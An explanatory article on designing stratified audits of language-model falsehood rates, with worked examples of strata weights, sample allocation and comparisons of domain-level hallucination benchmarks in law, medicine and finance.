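# Stratified sampling by domain and risk level when estimating how often language models state falsehoods

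## What a stratified falsehood audit is

A stratified falsehood audit estimates how often a large language model states things that are false. An auditor sorts the queries that people put to the model into groups, usually by domain (medicine, law, finance, current events, casual chat) and sometimes also by risk level, which is how much harm a false answer could do. The auditor assigns each query's risk level before seeing the answer. The auditor then draws answers at random from each group, checks them, and calculates an error rate for each group and for the model as a whole.

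Without the groups, an audit has three steps. The auditor draws some of the model's answers at random (the audit sample), checks every factual statement in them, and divides the number of answers that contain at least one false statement by the number checked. If 11 answers in a sample of 500 contain a falsehood, the estimated falsehood rate is 2.2%. Auditors use a sample because checking is expensive, even when an automated grader (a language model used to judge whether answers are false) does some of it.

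The result depends heavily on whether the auditor counts claims or answers. A falsehood rate is the share of answers that contain a falsehood. OpenAI used an automated grader with web access to check GPT-5.2's answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both the share of single claims that contain a factual error and the share of answers with at least one major factual error. Most answers contain many claims, so the rate per claim is far lower than the rate per answer, as OpenAI notes in *Introducing GPT-5.2*. If an answer makes 20 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the answer has an 18% chance of containing a falsehood.

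The measured rate also depends on how an audit defines error. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) checked by hand 800 chatbot answers from real conversations held between April and August 2023. They found hallucinations in 251 of them (31.4%), but their definition also covers answers that miss what the user asked or contradict themselves. The annotators put 157 answers (19.6%) in the category of conflict with known facts, the closest match to a falsehood rate. Both rates describe models that developers have since replaced.

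### Strata, weights and the aggregate rate

Statisticians call the groups strata, each one a stratum. Every query must belong to exactly one stratum, so that none is left out or counted twice. The stratum rate is the falsehood rate among the answers in that stratum. The stratum's weight is how much that rate counts toward the overall falsehood rate, and it is normally the stratum's share of all the model's answers.

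The overall figure is the aggregate rate. To get it, the auditor multiplies each stratum rate by its weight and adds up the products. With strata numbered from 1 to H, and with W_h and R_h for the weight and the rate of stratum h, the formula is:

R = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W_H R_H = Σ W_h R_h

The formula follows from counting the false answers in each stratum. If stratum h contains N_h of the model's N answers, it contains N_h × R_h false ones. Adding these counts over all strata and dividing by N gives the falsehood rate. Since W_h is N_h / N, this equals the weighted sum above.

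An auditor does not know the true stratum rates and uses the sample rates instead. Junker (2012), in *Stratified Sampling Examples*, a handout for a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, shows that this substitution introduces no systematic error as long as the draw within each stratum is random. The proof does not require the sample to have the same mix of strata as the traffic, so the weighted sum will be right on average whether the auditor takes 10 law answers or 1,000.

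The freedom to sample strata out of proportion to their size goes back to the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), Neyman took the idea and name of stratified sampling from Arthur Bowley, but dropped the restriction to proportional samples, the only kind Bowley had considered.

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a chatbot's traffic falls into five domains, with the shares and true falsehood rates below.

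| Domain | Share of answers (weight) | True falsehood rate | False answers per 10,000 answers | Share of all false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 70% | 1% | 70 | 31% |
| Current events | 15% | 4% | 60 | 27% |
| Finance | 8% | 3% | 24 | 11% |
| Medicine | 5% | 8% | 40 | 18% |
| Law | 2% | 15% | 30 | 13% |
| All answers | 100% | 2.24% | 224 | 100% |

The aggregate rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.08 × 3% + 0.05 × 8% + 0.02 × 15% = 2.24%, or about one answer in 45. Someone who asks this chatbot a legal question gets a falsehood about one time in seven. Legal answers are 2% of all answers but 13% of the false ones. Medical and legal questions make up 7% of the traffic and lead to the same number of false answers as casual chat, which makes up 70%.

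The falsehood rate in law has little effect on the aggregate rate. Suppose a new version of the model doubles the falsehood rate in law, from 15% to 30%, and halves the rate in casual chat, from 1% to 0.5%. The change in law adds 0.30 percentage points to the aggregate rate, and the change in casual chat subtracts 0.35. The aggregate rate falls to 2.19%, so anyone who looks only at that number will conclude that the model has become slightly more truthful.

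Weights also correct for sampling domains out of proportion to their share of traffic. An auditor who checks 100 answers from each of the five domains should expect to find 1 + 4 + 3 + 8 + 15 = 31 false ones among the 500, or 6.2%. That percentage depends on how the auditor divided the sample, so it is not a useful estimate for the traffic. Multiplying each stratum's rate by its weight and adding the results brings the estimate back to 2.24%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a study of models' reports on their own behavior, deliberately oversampled rare categories for human rating, then used category weights to undo this when correcting the rate of hallucinated reports.

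### Sorting before or after the draw

An auditor can also do a domain breakdown, which means drawing one random sample from all the traffic, checking it, and only then sorting the checked answers by domain. The resulting table looks the same as one from a stratified audit, with one error rate per domain, but the number of answers used to calculate each rate depends on chance.

In the invented example, a random sample of 500 answers contains 10 law answers on average, and between 4 and 16 in about 96% of such audits. More than one audit in five finds no false law answers. The breakdown then shows a falsehood rate of zero for law, which is actually the worst domain, and ranks it as the best domain or close to it. With a sample of 100, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains no law answers at all. This is much less of a problem for large domains. Casual chat, for example, gets about 350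 of the 500 answers, give or take 20 or so.

When the list of units doesn't show which ones belong to a domain, the number of units sampled from that domain is random. *Confidence intervals for domain parameters when the domain sample size is random* (Casady, Dorfman and Wang, 1998) develops special confidence intervals (ranges of true values compatible with the sample) for this case. Statistics Canada's *Sample design* recommends avoiding the problem where possible by making the domains of interest into strata at the design stage.

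OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.2 included a breakdown by domain. After assembling representative prompts, the company used a language-model classifier to pick out those on business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These subsets are not strata, because they leave out most everyday conversation, and so no weighting of their five rates could reproduce the overall figure. The breakdown is still suited to its purpose of showing how factuality varies by topic.

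Ren and colleagues came closer to stratified sampling. They filtered a million conversations down to about 25,600, grouped these into 24 clusters by the similarity of their opening queries, and decided in advance how many conversations to take from each cluster, in proportion to its size. A cluster of 2,062 conversations, for instance, supplied 32 of the final 400. Within each cluster, they took the conversations nearest the center, which are the most typical ones, instead of choosing at random. In *Survey Methods and Practices* (2003), Statistics Canada calls this general kind of design quota sampling and warns that nonrandom selection tends to favor typical cases and miss extreme ones. It is unknown whether typical queries draw more or fewer falsehoods than unusual ones, so the 31.4% could be too high or too low as an estimate for the 25,600.

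To sort queries before sampling, the auditor needs to know the domain of every query that might enter the sample, including the great majority that nobody will ever check. This is often practical for language models. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, describe evaluators as usually knowing each input's domain or class already but having to pay for every human rating or expert review. Where the domains are unknown, the auditor can use a method from the Statistics Canada manual, which is to draw a large first sample, collect only inexpensive information on it, and use that to choose a smaller second sample for the expensive questions. For example, an auditor could sort 50,000 random queries by domain, find around 1,000 on law, and send 100 of those to the fact-checkers.

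### Three purposes that can conflict

The manual gives three main reasons for stratifying that also apply to a falsehood audit. Stratifying can make the aggregate rate more precise. It can secure enough answers in every stratum to estimate a usable rate for each. It can also protect against an unlucky draw by guaranteeing that the audit includes answers from rare domains.

Precision, which textbooks tend to put first, may be the weakest of the three reasons to stratify a falsehood audit. Stratifying improves precision when the units within a stratum resemble each other and the strata differ. Junker illustrates this by drawing 30 balls from three urns of 100 balls each to estimate the share of yellow ones. When the urns are 10%, 50% and 90% yellow, taking 10 balls from each urn cuts the margin of error from 17.3 to 13.6 percentage points. When they are 10%, 20% and 30% yellow, the margins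 with and without stratifying are nearly the same, at about 14 points. Falsehood rates of 1% to 15% are much more like the second set of urns. Most answers are true in every domain, so knowing the domain does little to predict whether a particular answer is false. For the invented chatbot and a sample of 500, the standard error of the aggregate rate (roughly, the typical distance between estimate and truth) is 0.66 percentage points for a plain random sample and 0.65 for a stratified one of the same proportions, a gain too small to justify sorting 50,000 queries.

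Stratifying is therefore useful mainly for estimating the rate in each stratum, but a sample designed for that can make the aggregate estimate less precise. A sample of 500 that mirrors the traffic contains 350 answers from casual chat and 10 from law. If the true falsehood rate in law is 15%, the standard error of the law estimate is about 11 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless. Taking 100 answers from each domain reduces that standard error to about 3.6 points. But casual chat, which carries 70% of the weight, then has 100 answers instead of 350, and the standard error of the aggregate rate rises from 0.65 to 0.78 points. *Stratification*, a chapter of a sampling textbook, contains the same warning that equal samples from every region are a poor way to estimate a national figure.

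Finding a false answer in a stratum takes fewer answers than estimating a usable falsehood rate. Twenty law answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one false one, enough to alert an auditor to a problem, but the standard error of the law rate would still be about 8 percentage points. *CoEval* (2026), a system that generates test questions for comparing language models, guarantees each stratum a much larger sample. It divides the total number of questions by the number of strata and gives every stratum at least that many, so that common cases cannot swamp rare ones. With 500 questions and five strata, each stratum would get 100.

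Junker is not very worried about the conflict. In his example, a survey about sports facilities, student athletes form a small stratum of special interest. He advises interviewing more of them, since this harms nothing else in the survey and slightly improves the overall estimate. He is right if the extra interviews are added to the others. But an auditor with a fixed budget for fact-checking can check more law answers only by checking fewer in other domains, so the conflict returns. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) instead starts from how much error is tolerable in each stratum and in the aggregate, then computes the smallest sample that satisfies every requirement. This calculation determines the budget, but someone still has to decide how much error in law is tolerable.

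Neyman allocation divides a sample among strata to make the estimate of the aggregate rate as precise as possible, without separately considering the stratum rates. It suits an auditor whose pass rule, the condition a model must meet to pass the audit, refers only to the aggregate rate. If the rule also limits the falsehood rate in law, the auditor needs enough law answers to tell whether the model meets that limit, even if this makes the estimate of the aggregate rate less precise.

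## How far error rates differ between domains

The invented chatbot gives false answers fifteen times as often in law as in casual chat. Real models also do worse in some domains than in others, but it is hard to say by how much. Studies that cover several domains tend to be small or limited to one model, and detailed studies of medicine or finance count errors that an audit of falsehoods would leave out.

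### Rates by topic in real conversations

Ren and colleagues checked conversations on topics ranging from algebra to flirting and calculated a hallucination rate for each of the 24 clusters. Eight of the rates are below.

| Topic of cluster | Answers with a hallucination | Number of answers must be a multiple of |
|---|---|---|
| Math and number problems | 60.00% | 5 |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60.00% | 5 |
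| Medical and health information | 36.36% | 11 |
| Geography and world affairs | 32.14% | 28 |
| Finance and investment | 28.13% | 32 |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17.07% | 41 |
| Casual conversation and greetings | 14.29% | 7 |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0.00% | (any number) |

The paper reports these rates without the counts behind them, but the rates narrow down the possible counts. In a small cluster, a rate of 36.36% must come from 4 answers out of 11, 8 out of 22, 12 out of 33 and so on. The average cluster has about 33 answers, from 17 conversations. If 12 of 33 medical answers contained a hallucination, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 53%. If 9 of 32 finance answers did, it runs from about 16% to 45%. The hallucination rate in these conversations could therefore be much higher for medicine than for finance, or somewhat lower.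 The gap between math and casual conversation is probably real, unless both clusters are very small.

The 0% rate for "legal concepts" is not evidence that the models were good at law. GPT-4o named each cluster from a list of its most typical words, and this cluster's list includes "legal" but also "offense", "twins", "universe" and "paragraphs". Five other clusters also had a rate of 0%, including jokes and two kinds of greetings. A cluster of four answers with a true rate of 31.4%, the average for the whole benchmark, would show no hallucinations 22% of the time.

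The rates also pool answers from 25 models. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, accounts for 46% of the 400 conversations, and GPT-4 accounts for five. Annotators with backgrounds in computer science judged all the answers, including the medical ones. Three of them labeled the first 200 conversations with moderate agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and one person labeled the other 200 alone.

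### A larger sample and a smaller spread

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) tested Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a small model built for Arabic, on 4,000 Arabic questions, 1,000 in each of four domains. Experts marked an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it was wrong, fabricated, unsupported or misleading, even if the main point was right. The hallucination rate was 49.7% for Islamic knowledge, 47.5% for geography, 46.4% for science and 35.3% for history. With samples of this size, chance cannot plausibly explain the low rate for history, though it could explain the differences among the other three.

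Knowing the domain of a question still does little to predict whether the answer is wrong. The authors measure this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (domain and error are unrelated) to 1 (the domain settles whether the answer is wrong). The calculation starts from chi-squared, a statistic for how far the counts depart from what one would expect if all domains had the same rate. Equal rates would mean about 447 hallucinated answers per domain. The real counts run from 353 to 497, and chi-squared comes to 50.19. When there are only two possible outcomes, V is the square root of chi-squared divided by the number of answers:

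V = √(χ² / n) = √(50.19 / 4,000) = 0.112

Domain accounts for about 1.3% of the variation in outcomes (the square of V). In all four domains, more than half of the answers contain no hallucinations, so the best guess about any single answer is that it contains none, whatever its domain.

Error rates can differ widely between domains even when V is low, because V also tends to be low when errors are rare. The invented chatbot has a V of only 0.17, although its error rate differs fifteenfold between law and casual chat. V measures how well domain predicts individual answers, but someone with a legal question cares about the error rate in law, which can be alarming even when V is close to zero.

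Differences in the questions or the experts could also explain some of the gap between domains. One expert per domain checked the questions and labeled the answers. If the history questions were easier, or the history expert more lenient, the error rate for history would be lower even if the model knew no more about history than about other subjects. Independent reviewers agreed closely with the experts' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.92), which makes leniency less likely but doesn't show that the questions were equally difficult.

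The ranking changes if one counts errors instead of answers, and geography becomes the worst domain. The annotators marked 806 errors in the geography answers and 686 in the answers on Islamic knowledge. The types of error also varied: about 29% of geography errors were fabrications, while 93% of science errors contradicted known facts, such as by giving a wrong number or confusing a definition.

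### Medicine, finance and law

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on 100 medical cases based on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists. A 2026 revision focuses on 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

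These rates measure severe errors rather than falsehoods. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed, and an answer can omit such a test without stating anything false. The benchmark also grades errors by the harm they could do, so a harmless falsehood would not appear in these figures.

The benchmark also cannot reliably show which medical specialties have the highest error rates. It has ten cases from each of ten specialties, so one case changes a specialty's rate by ten percentage points. Wu and colleagues add ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. But a model that fails on one version of a case tends to fail on the others, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between outcomes for the same case. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the number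 of tasks by 1 + (11 − 1) × the correlation, which makes the 110 tasks in a specialty equivalent to only about 12 to 18 independent ones.

The headline figure for finance is much higher. It comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects like pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, five times each, and found mistakes 57% of the time. Saturn's customers compete with free chatbots, so the company could benefit from a finding that chatbots give bad advice.

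The marking was also very strict. According to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Omissions, such as missing figures, limits and deadlines, made up 55.5% of the failures. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% and outdated regulatory guidance 2.3%, together about 5% of all answers. If every failure that Saturn did not classify as an omission involved a false statement, about 25% of all answers would contain one. The falsehood rate is therefore probably between 5% and 25%, which is worrying for pensions and taxes but less than half of the headline figure.

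Failure rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, failed 39% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time on average, and paid models 49%.

The often-quoted hallucination rates of 58% to 88% for law date from 2024 and belong to models that developers have since replaced. *Can you trust AI*, a test of chatbots by the British consumer organization Which?, reports that the chatbots often overlooked that rules can differ between the regions of the UK, especially on legal questions. The same statement can be true in England and false in Scotland, so the auditor has to decide whether an answer that fails to mention this is false or merely incomplete.

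AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 short questions on law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Each question is difficult enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models have no web access and are told to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The best model scored 4.8 in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

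The leaderboard's chart of domain scores is little help in finding a model's worst domain, because Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each domain, coloring the best model green and the worst red. A model could be green in law and still make more mistakes there than in any other domain. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Since no one model led in every domain, the gaps between domains must differ from model to model, and an auditor has to measure them for each one.

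### Why the figures do not line up

It is tempting to put these results side by side and read off which domain is most dangerous.

| Source | Questions | Systems | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Real conversations | 25 models from 2023 | A falsehood, a contradiction or a missed request | 31.4% |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Arabic questions written by experts | One small model | Any wrong, unsupported or misleading claim | 44.7% |
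| Wu and colleagues | Doctors' requests for specialist advice | 24 recent systems | Potential for severe harm, including through omissions | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Saturn | Personal finance | 17 current models | Any required element wrong or missing | 57% |
| Artificial Analysis | Short questions for experts | Claude Fable 5.1 | A wrong answer (declining to answer is not an error) | About 24% |

Chatbots do worse at finance than at medicine in this table, but the studies used different standards. Saturn failed an answer for leaving out a deadline, while Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if three physicians unanimously rated it so. Swapping the standards might well reverse the order. The figures also vary within medicine, depending on the question and the measure. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes an automated system for judging medical answers, cites a physician-led evaluation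 that found 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patient questions unsafe.

The denominator of an error rate can matter as much as the definition of an error. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and scored 43, which implies that it answered about 24% incorrectly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.1 that is 24 out of 33, or about 73%. Comparing this with the 31.4% for real conversations from 2023 would make it seem that models had become far less truthful. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. A model can get such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer.

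Another problem is that many benchmarks contain only hard questions. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on leading models to make sure the set was challenging enough. Discarding the questions that models answer easily raises the error rate in every domain, and probably raises it most where real users ask mostly easy questions. The gaps between domains on such a benchmark can therefore be smaller than those an auditor would find in real traffic, or even reversed.

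Models with access to outside sources also have an advantage. The four clinical tools that Wu and colleagues tested, all of which search medical references, made the fewest severe errors. AA-Omniscience measures only what a model can recall. Searching probably helps most with facts that change, such as tax limits or the news, so a test without web access could make models look less reliable on finance and current events, relative to other domains, than they are for people whose chatbot can search.

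The choice of grader can also change the measured error rates. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which language models acting as judges hardly agreed on absolute scores (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement), although each was consistent with itself. By contrast, the grader that Wu and colleagues used agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. A consistently strict grader barely distorts a comparison of domains within one study, but it can invalidate a comparison between studies with different graders.

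A fair comparison of domains requires the same model to answer real questions from each domain, with errors judged by the same standard. Ren and colleagues come close, but they pool 25 models and have too few answers. OpenAI's breakdown for GPT-5.2 comes closer because it covers a single model and prompts representative of real use.

### Domain or difficulty

In Saturn's test, the models failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation. They failed 88% of the time on hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models got 99% of the harder questions wrong. The gap between easy and hard questions within finance is 42 percentage points, compared with 14 points between the best and worst of the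 four domains in the Arabic corpus.

Some of the 42-point gap may come from the marking. When an answer must contain every required element to pass, questions that require more elements are harder to pass, even if the model is equally good at each element. A model that gets each element right 80% of the time would pass 51% of questions with three elements and 11% of questions with ten. These rates are close to Saturn's actual pass rates of 54% and 12%. Falsehood rates rise with the number of claims per answer in the same way.

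In the Arabic corpus, question length predicted hallucinations better than domain did, although both were weak predictors. Bekhouche and colleagues found hallucinations in 42.5% of answers to questions of up to five words, 39.0% for six to ten words, 52.2% for 11 to 20 words, and 77.7% for longer questions, of which there were only 188. The counts behind these percentages give a Cramér's V of 0.18 for length, against 0.112 for domain on the same answers, so length accounts for 3.3% of the variation in outcomes and domain for 1.3%. The researchers suggest that longer questions contain more constraints and ask for more facts, but they warn against treating the association as causal. Question length is also easy for an auditor to measure.

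Wu and colleagues' results suggest something similar for medicine. The correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case means that differences between cases within this one domain account for at least half of the variation in outcomes. Some cases are evidently much harder than others. Part of the variation could reflect differences between specialties, but a "medicine" stratum would mix them anyway.

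The highest error rates in the real conversations also have more to do with the type of question than with the subject. Arithmetic and dates, at 60%, require kinds of reasoning that can come up in any domain. A question about compound interest is both finance and math, and a question about a drug dose is both medicine and math. If a model gets those questions wrong, sorting by domain will spread the errors over several strata and give each one a middling error rate.

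Domain is most useful for predicting errors when it separates requests that call for facts from those that do not. In the real conversations, the clusters on medicine, science, geography, translation and finance all had error rates between 28% and 36%, a spread that chance could produce. Business emails and casual conversation were at 17% or below, and jokes were at zero. A reply to a greeting, for example, contains little that could be false. A model's traffic includes many requests of both kinds, so even a rough sorting by domain will find real differences. Among fact-heavy domains, the difficulty or type of question is likely to predict errors better than domain does.

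A hospital still needs a medical stratum, even if the rate there turns out to be the same as in geography. But a domain's rate is an average over its easy and hard questions, so it depends on how many of each people ask. With Saturn's failure rates of 46% and 88%, the same model would fail on 50% of a set of finance questions that is nine-tenths easy and one-tenth hard, and on 67% of a set split evenly. A domain average can also hide a bad subgroup, just as the aggregate rate can hide a bad domain. The invented chatbot's 15% in law could consist of a 5% falsehood rate on the four-fifths of legal questions that are simple and 55% on the rest. Someone with a complicated legal problem would then be more likely than not to get a false answer, even though the audit had a separate stratum for law.

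## Defining the strata and sorting queries into them

Well-chosen strata make it less likely that a stratum's overall rate hides a subgroup of queries with a high rate of falsehoods. Each stratum needs its own fact-checked answers, so splitting every domain into ever smaller groups is too expensive. The auditor has to choose which differences between queries justify a separate rate, then sort the queries accurately enough for those rates to be meaningful.

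### Which domains, and how many

The invented chatbot's five domains leave out some consequential subjects, such as government services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,000 synthetic questions and answers based on the British government's public information. Its premise is that misinformation on these subjects could do severe harm that nobody notices. A question about housing benefit might be sorted into law, finance or casual chat, and none of the five rates would show how often the model states falsehoods about benefits.

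People who work in a field usually know where its important divisions lie. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that a team cannot write good tests outside its own expertise because it does not know which distinctions matter there. They wrote their questions on voting with a political consultant, who knew that registration deadlines and ID requirements vary between US states. For medicine, they wrote the questions themselves and asked a physician only for the answers. They concluded that experts have to take part from the start.

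Software can also group queries by meaning, which may reveal subjects that nobody thought to list. In *Coverage Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026) divided a nutrition-science benchmark for search systems into 326 clusters of related concepts. About 30% of the benchmark's queries were about tumor biology, while many large parts of the document collection had few or no queries. When the researchers wrote new queries for some neglected clusters, the search systems did fairly well on cancer cell lines and much worse on statistical methods.

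Such clusters need changes before they can be used as strata. Klearman and colleagues allowed a query to belong to several clusters, so an auditor would have to choose one for each query. They also recommend clusters that people can describe in plain words, which would exclude the jumbled "legal concepts" cluster in Ren and colleagues' study. Checking 100 answers in each of 326 strata would also require 32,600 fact-checks.

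Even 25 strata would get only 20 answers each from a budget of 500, too few for usable rates, so there is pressure to merge domains. Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot joins finance, medicine and law into a single stratum called "professional advice". These domains make up 8%, 5% and 2% of the traffic, and their falsehood rates are 3%, 8% and 15%. The merged rate is

(0.08 × 3% + 0.05 × 8% + 0.02 × 15%) / 0.15 = 0.94% / 0.15 ≈ 6.3%

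The merged rate of 6.3% for "professional advice" looks tolerable, but it is less than half the 15% rate in law. The aggregate rate doesn't reveal the problem, because it is 2.24% with or without the merger. Merging can also hide large changes. If the rate in law doubled to 30% and the rate in medicine fell from 8% to 2%, the merged rate would still be 6.3%.

If only the merged rate is known, a domain's falsehood rate could be as high as the merged rate divided by the domain's share of the stratum. That maximum assumes all the false answers in the stratum come from that domain, and it is higher for smaller domains. Law is 2/15 of "professional advice", or 13.3%, and 6.3% divided by 13.3% is 47%. The published figure is therefore compatible with any falsehood rate in law from zero to 47%.

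Merging domains into one stratum does little damage when they have similar rates of false statements and their mistakes harm users about equally. Before a first audit, nobody knows whether the rates are similar, so it is safer to start with consequential domains in separate strata. An auditor can always combine two strata later but cannot reliably split one after drawing the sample.

### Dividing lines inside a domain

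Even a separate stratum for law mixes very different queries. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that benchmarks overstate how well language models serve people without a lawyer. A typical benchmark question gives only the relevant facts, in a sensible order, because an expert has prepared it. People who represent themselves tend to bury the important facts in a long story or leave them out, and some start from a mistaken idea of the law. According to research that Lou and Shin cite, about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer.

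Their own experiment gives little evidence about the size of the gap, because lawyers wrote all the underlying questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and added either typos or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models, all now old, generally did worse on the altered questions, and their ranking changed.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what laypeople leave out when they ask for legal advice. Eight law students and eight other undergraduates each had two minutes to read about a real civil case, then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. The requests were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. The researchers also wrote two versions of a consultation for each of 432 Chinese civil cases, one complete and one without the facts central to the dispute. Claude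 Opus 5 predicted the courts' rulings with an agreement score of 0.646 from the complete versions and 0.431 from the incomplete ones (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The drop is large enough to justify separating lay from professional queries in law if the chatbot has many users of both kinds, even though a wrong prediction is not quite the same as a false statement and real laypeople leave out less than these incomplete consultations did. The wording of a query often indicates which kind of user wrote it, and the type of account can help too. For example, a lawyer might cite a statute, while a tenant might describe their landlord.

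Queries can also be divided by geography. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from this 2026 benchmark, describes accurate answers to many of the questions. But where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented one part's rules as if they applied across the UK. Which? noticed the same problem in its own test.

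The auditor can use a lawyer's list of subjects to separate questions whose answer varies within the UK from questions with a single nationwide answer. A stratum for each of the four nations would not work, because many users do not mention where they live. Full Fact's benchmark is too narrow to supply a rate for either group. Seventy days of questions could produce up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but all to the same 22 questions. Repeating the questions does help the auditor check whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day.

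Differences between countries can be much larger. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. Some were trick questions with no correct article. The models cited a wrong, nonexistent or repealed article in 0% to 8% of responses about the EU's law and 38% to 53% of responses about Saudi Arabia's. Their overall rates, from 20% to 26%, are too high for the EU's law and too low for Saudi Arabia's.

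The gap could be even harder to see in real traffic than in this benchmark, which has equal numbers of questions on the two laws. One model, Nemotron-3-Super, had rates of 2% on the EU law and 53% on the other. If nine-tenths of its users asked about the EU law, its overall rate would be about 7%.

Sorting these questions by language would not have exposed the problem, since the models did about equally well in English and Arabic. Language may matter more for current events. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a performance gap for news in Hindi and chatbots' tendency to rely on English-language sources even for questions about non-English news. Subdivisions can differ between domains because their usefulness depends on the domain.

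### Risk level and severity

Domain is only a rough guide to how much harm a false answer could do. The meaning of "habeas corpus" and the deadline for responding to an eviction notice are both legal questions, but only a wrong answer about the deadline could lead to someone losing their home.

Severity, meaning the harm that a particular falsehood could do, cannot define a sampling stratum. An auditor has to know which answers belong to a stratum before checking any of them, and nobody can tell how harmful a falsehood is before finding it. A stratum of "severe falsehoods" would also have a falsehood rate of 100% by definition, and true answers would not belong to any stratum.

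The auditor can assign a risk level from the query alone, so every query can have one before sampling. A query's risk level can differ widely from the severity of a falsehood in the answer. For example, an answer to a high-risk query about chemotherapy might get only the year of a drug's approval wrong, which is harmless. The auditor can record severity during fact-checking and report how often severe falsehoods occurred in each stratum.

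Risk levels based on queries stay the same when the model changes, which makes it possible to compare two models stratum by stratum. Strata could also be based on an automated grader's guesses about which answers contain a dangerous mistake. Those strata would be legitimate because the grader would read every answer and make its guesses before the sample is drawn, but a new version of the model would give different answers and so move queries from one stratum to another.

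The simplest way to set risk levels is by domain, such as high for law, medicine and finance and low for everything else. Setting them by the decision the user faces takes more work. An auditor could also use a legal list, such as Annex III of the EU AI Act, which names the areas in which AI systems count as high-risk. These methods give different risk levels even for simple queries.

| Query | By domain | By the user's decision | By Annex III |
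|---|---|---|---|
| What does "habeas corpus" mean? | High | Low | Not listed |
| How long do I have to respond to an eviction notice? | High | High | Not listed |
| Can I put the white mushrooms from my garden in a soup? | Low | High | Not listed |
| A bank's request to rate a loan applicant's creditworthiness | High | High | Listed |

Assigning one risk level to each domain requires no extra work, but the level then adds no information beyond the domain itself. This method also misses dangerous questions in generally harmless domains, such as a question about mushrooms.

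The legal list is a poor fit because it classifies systems, and an auditor needs to classify queries. *Annex III* covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Its text has not changed since the EU adopted the Act, but a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for these areas from August 2026 to December 2027. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The entry on justice, for example, covers systems that help judicial authorities interpret and apply the law, which differ from a general chatbot that explains eviction rules to a tenant. Medicine appears only in a few places, such as emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance.

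Applied literally, the list would tend to give every query to a chatbot the same risk level, which makes it useless for stratifying. An auditor can still get ideas from it by considering the people affected by the listed decisions. European lawmakers consider decisions about loans, jobs and asylum high-risk, and someone who has been refused one of these could lose an appeal because of a false answer about how to make it. The auditor would have to add decisions that aren't on the list, such as how much of a medicine to take.

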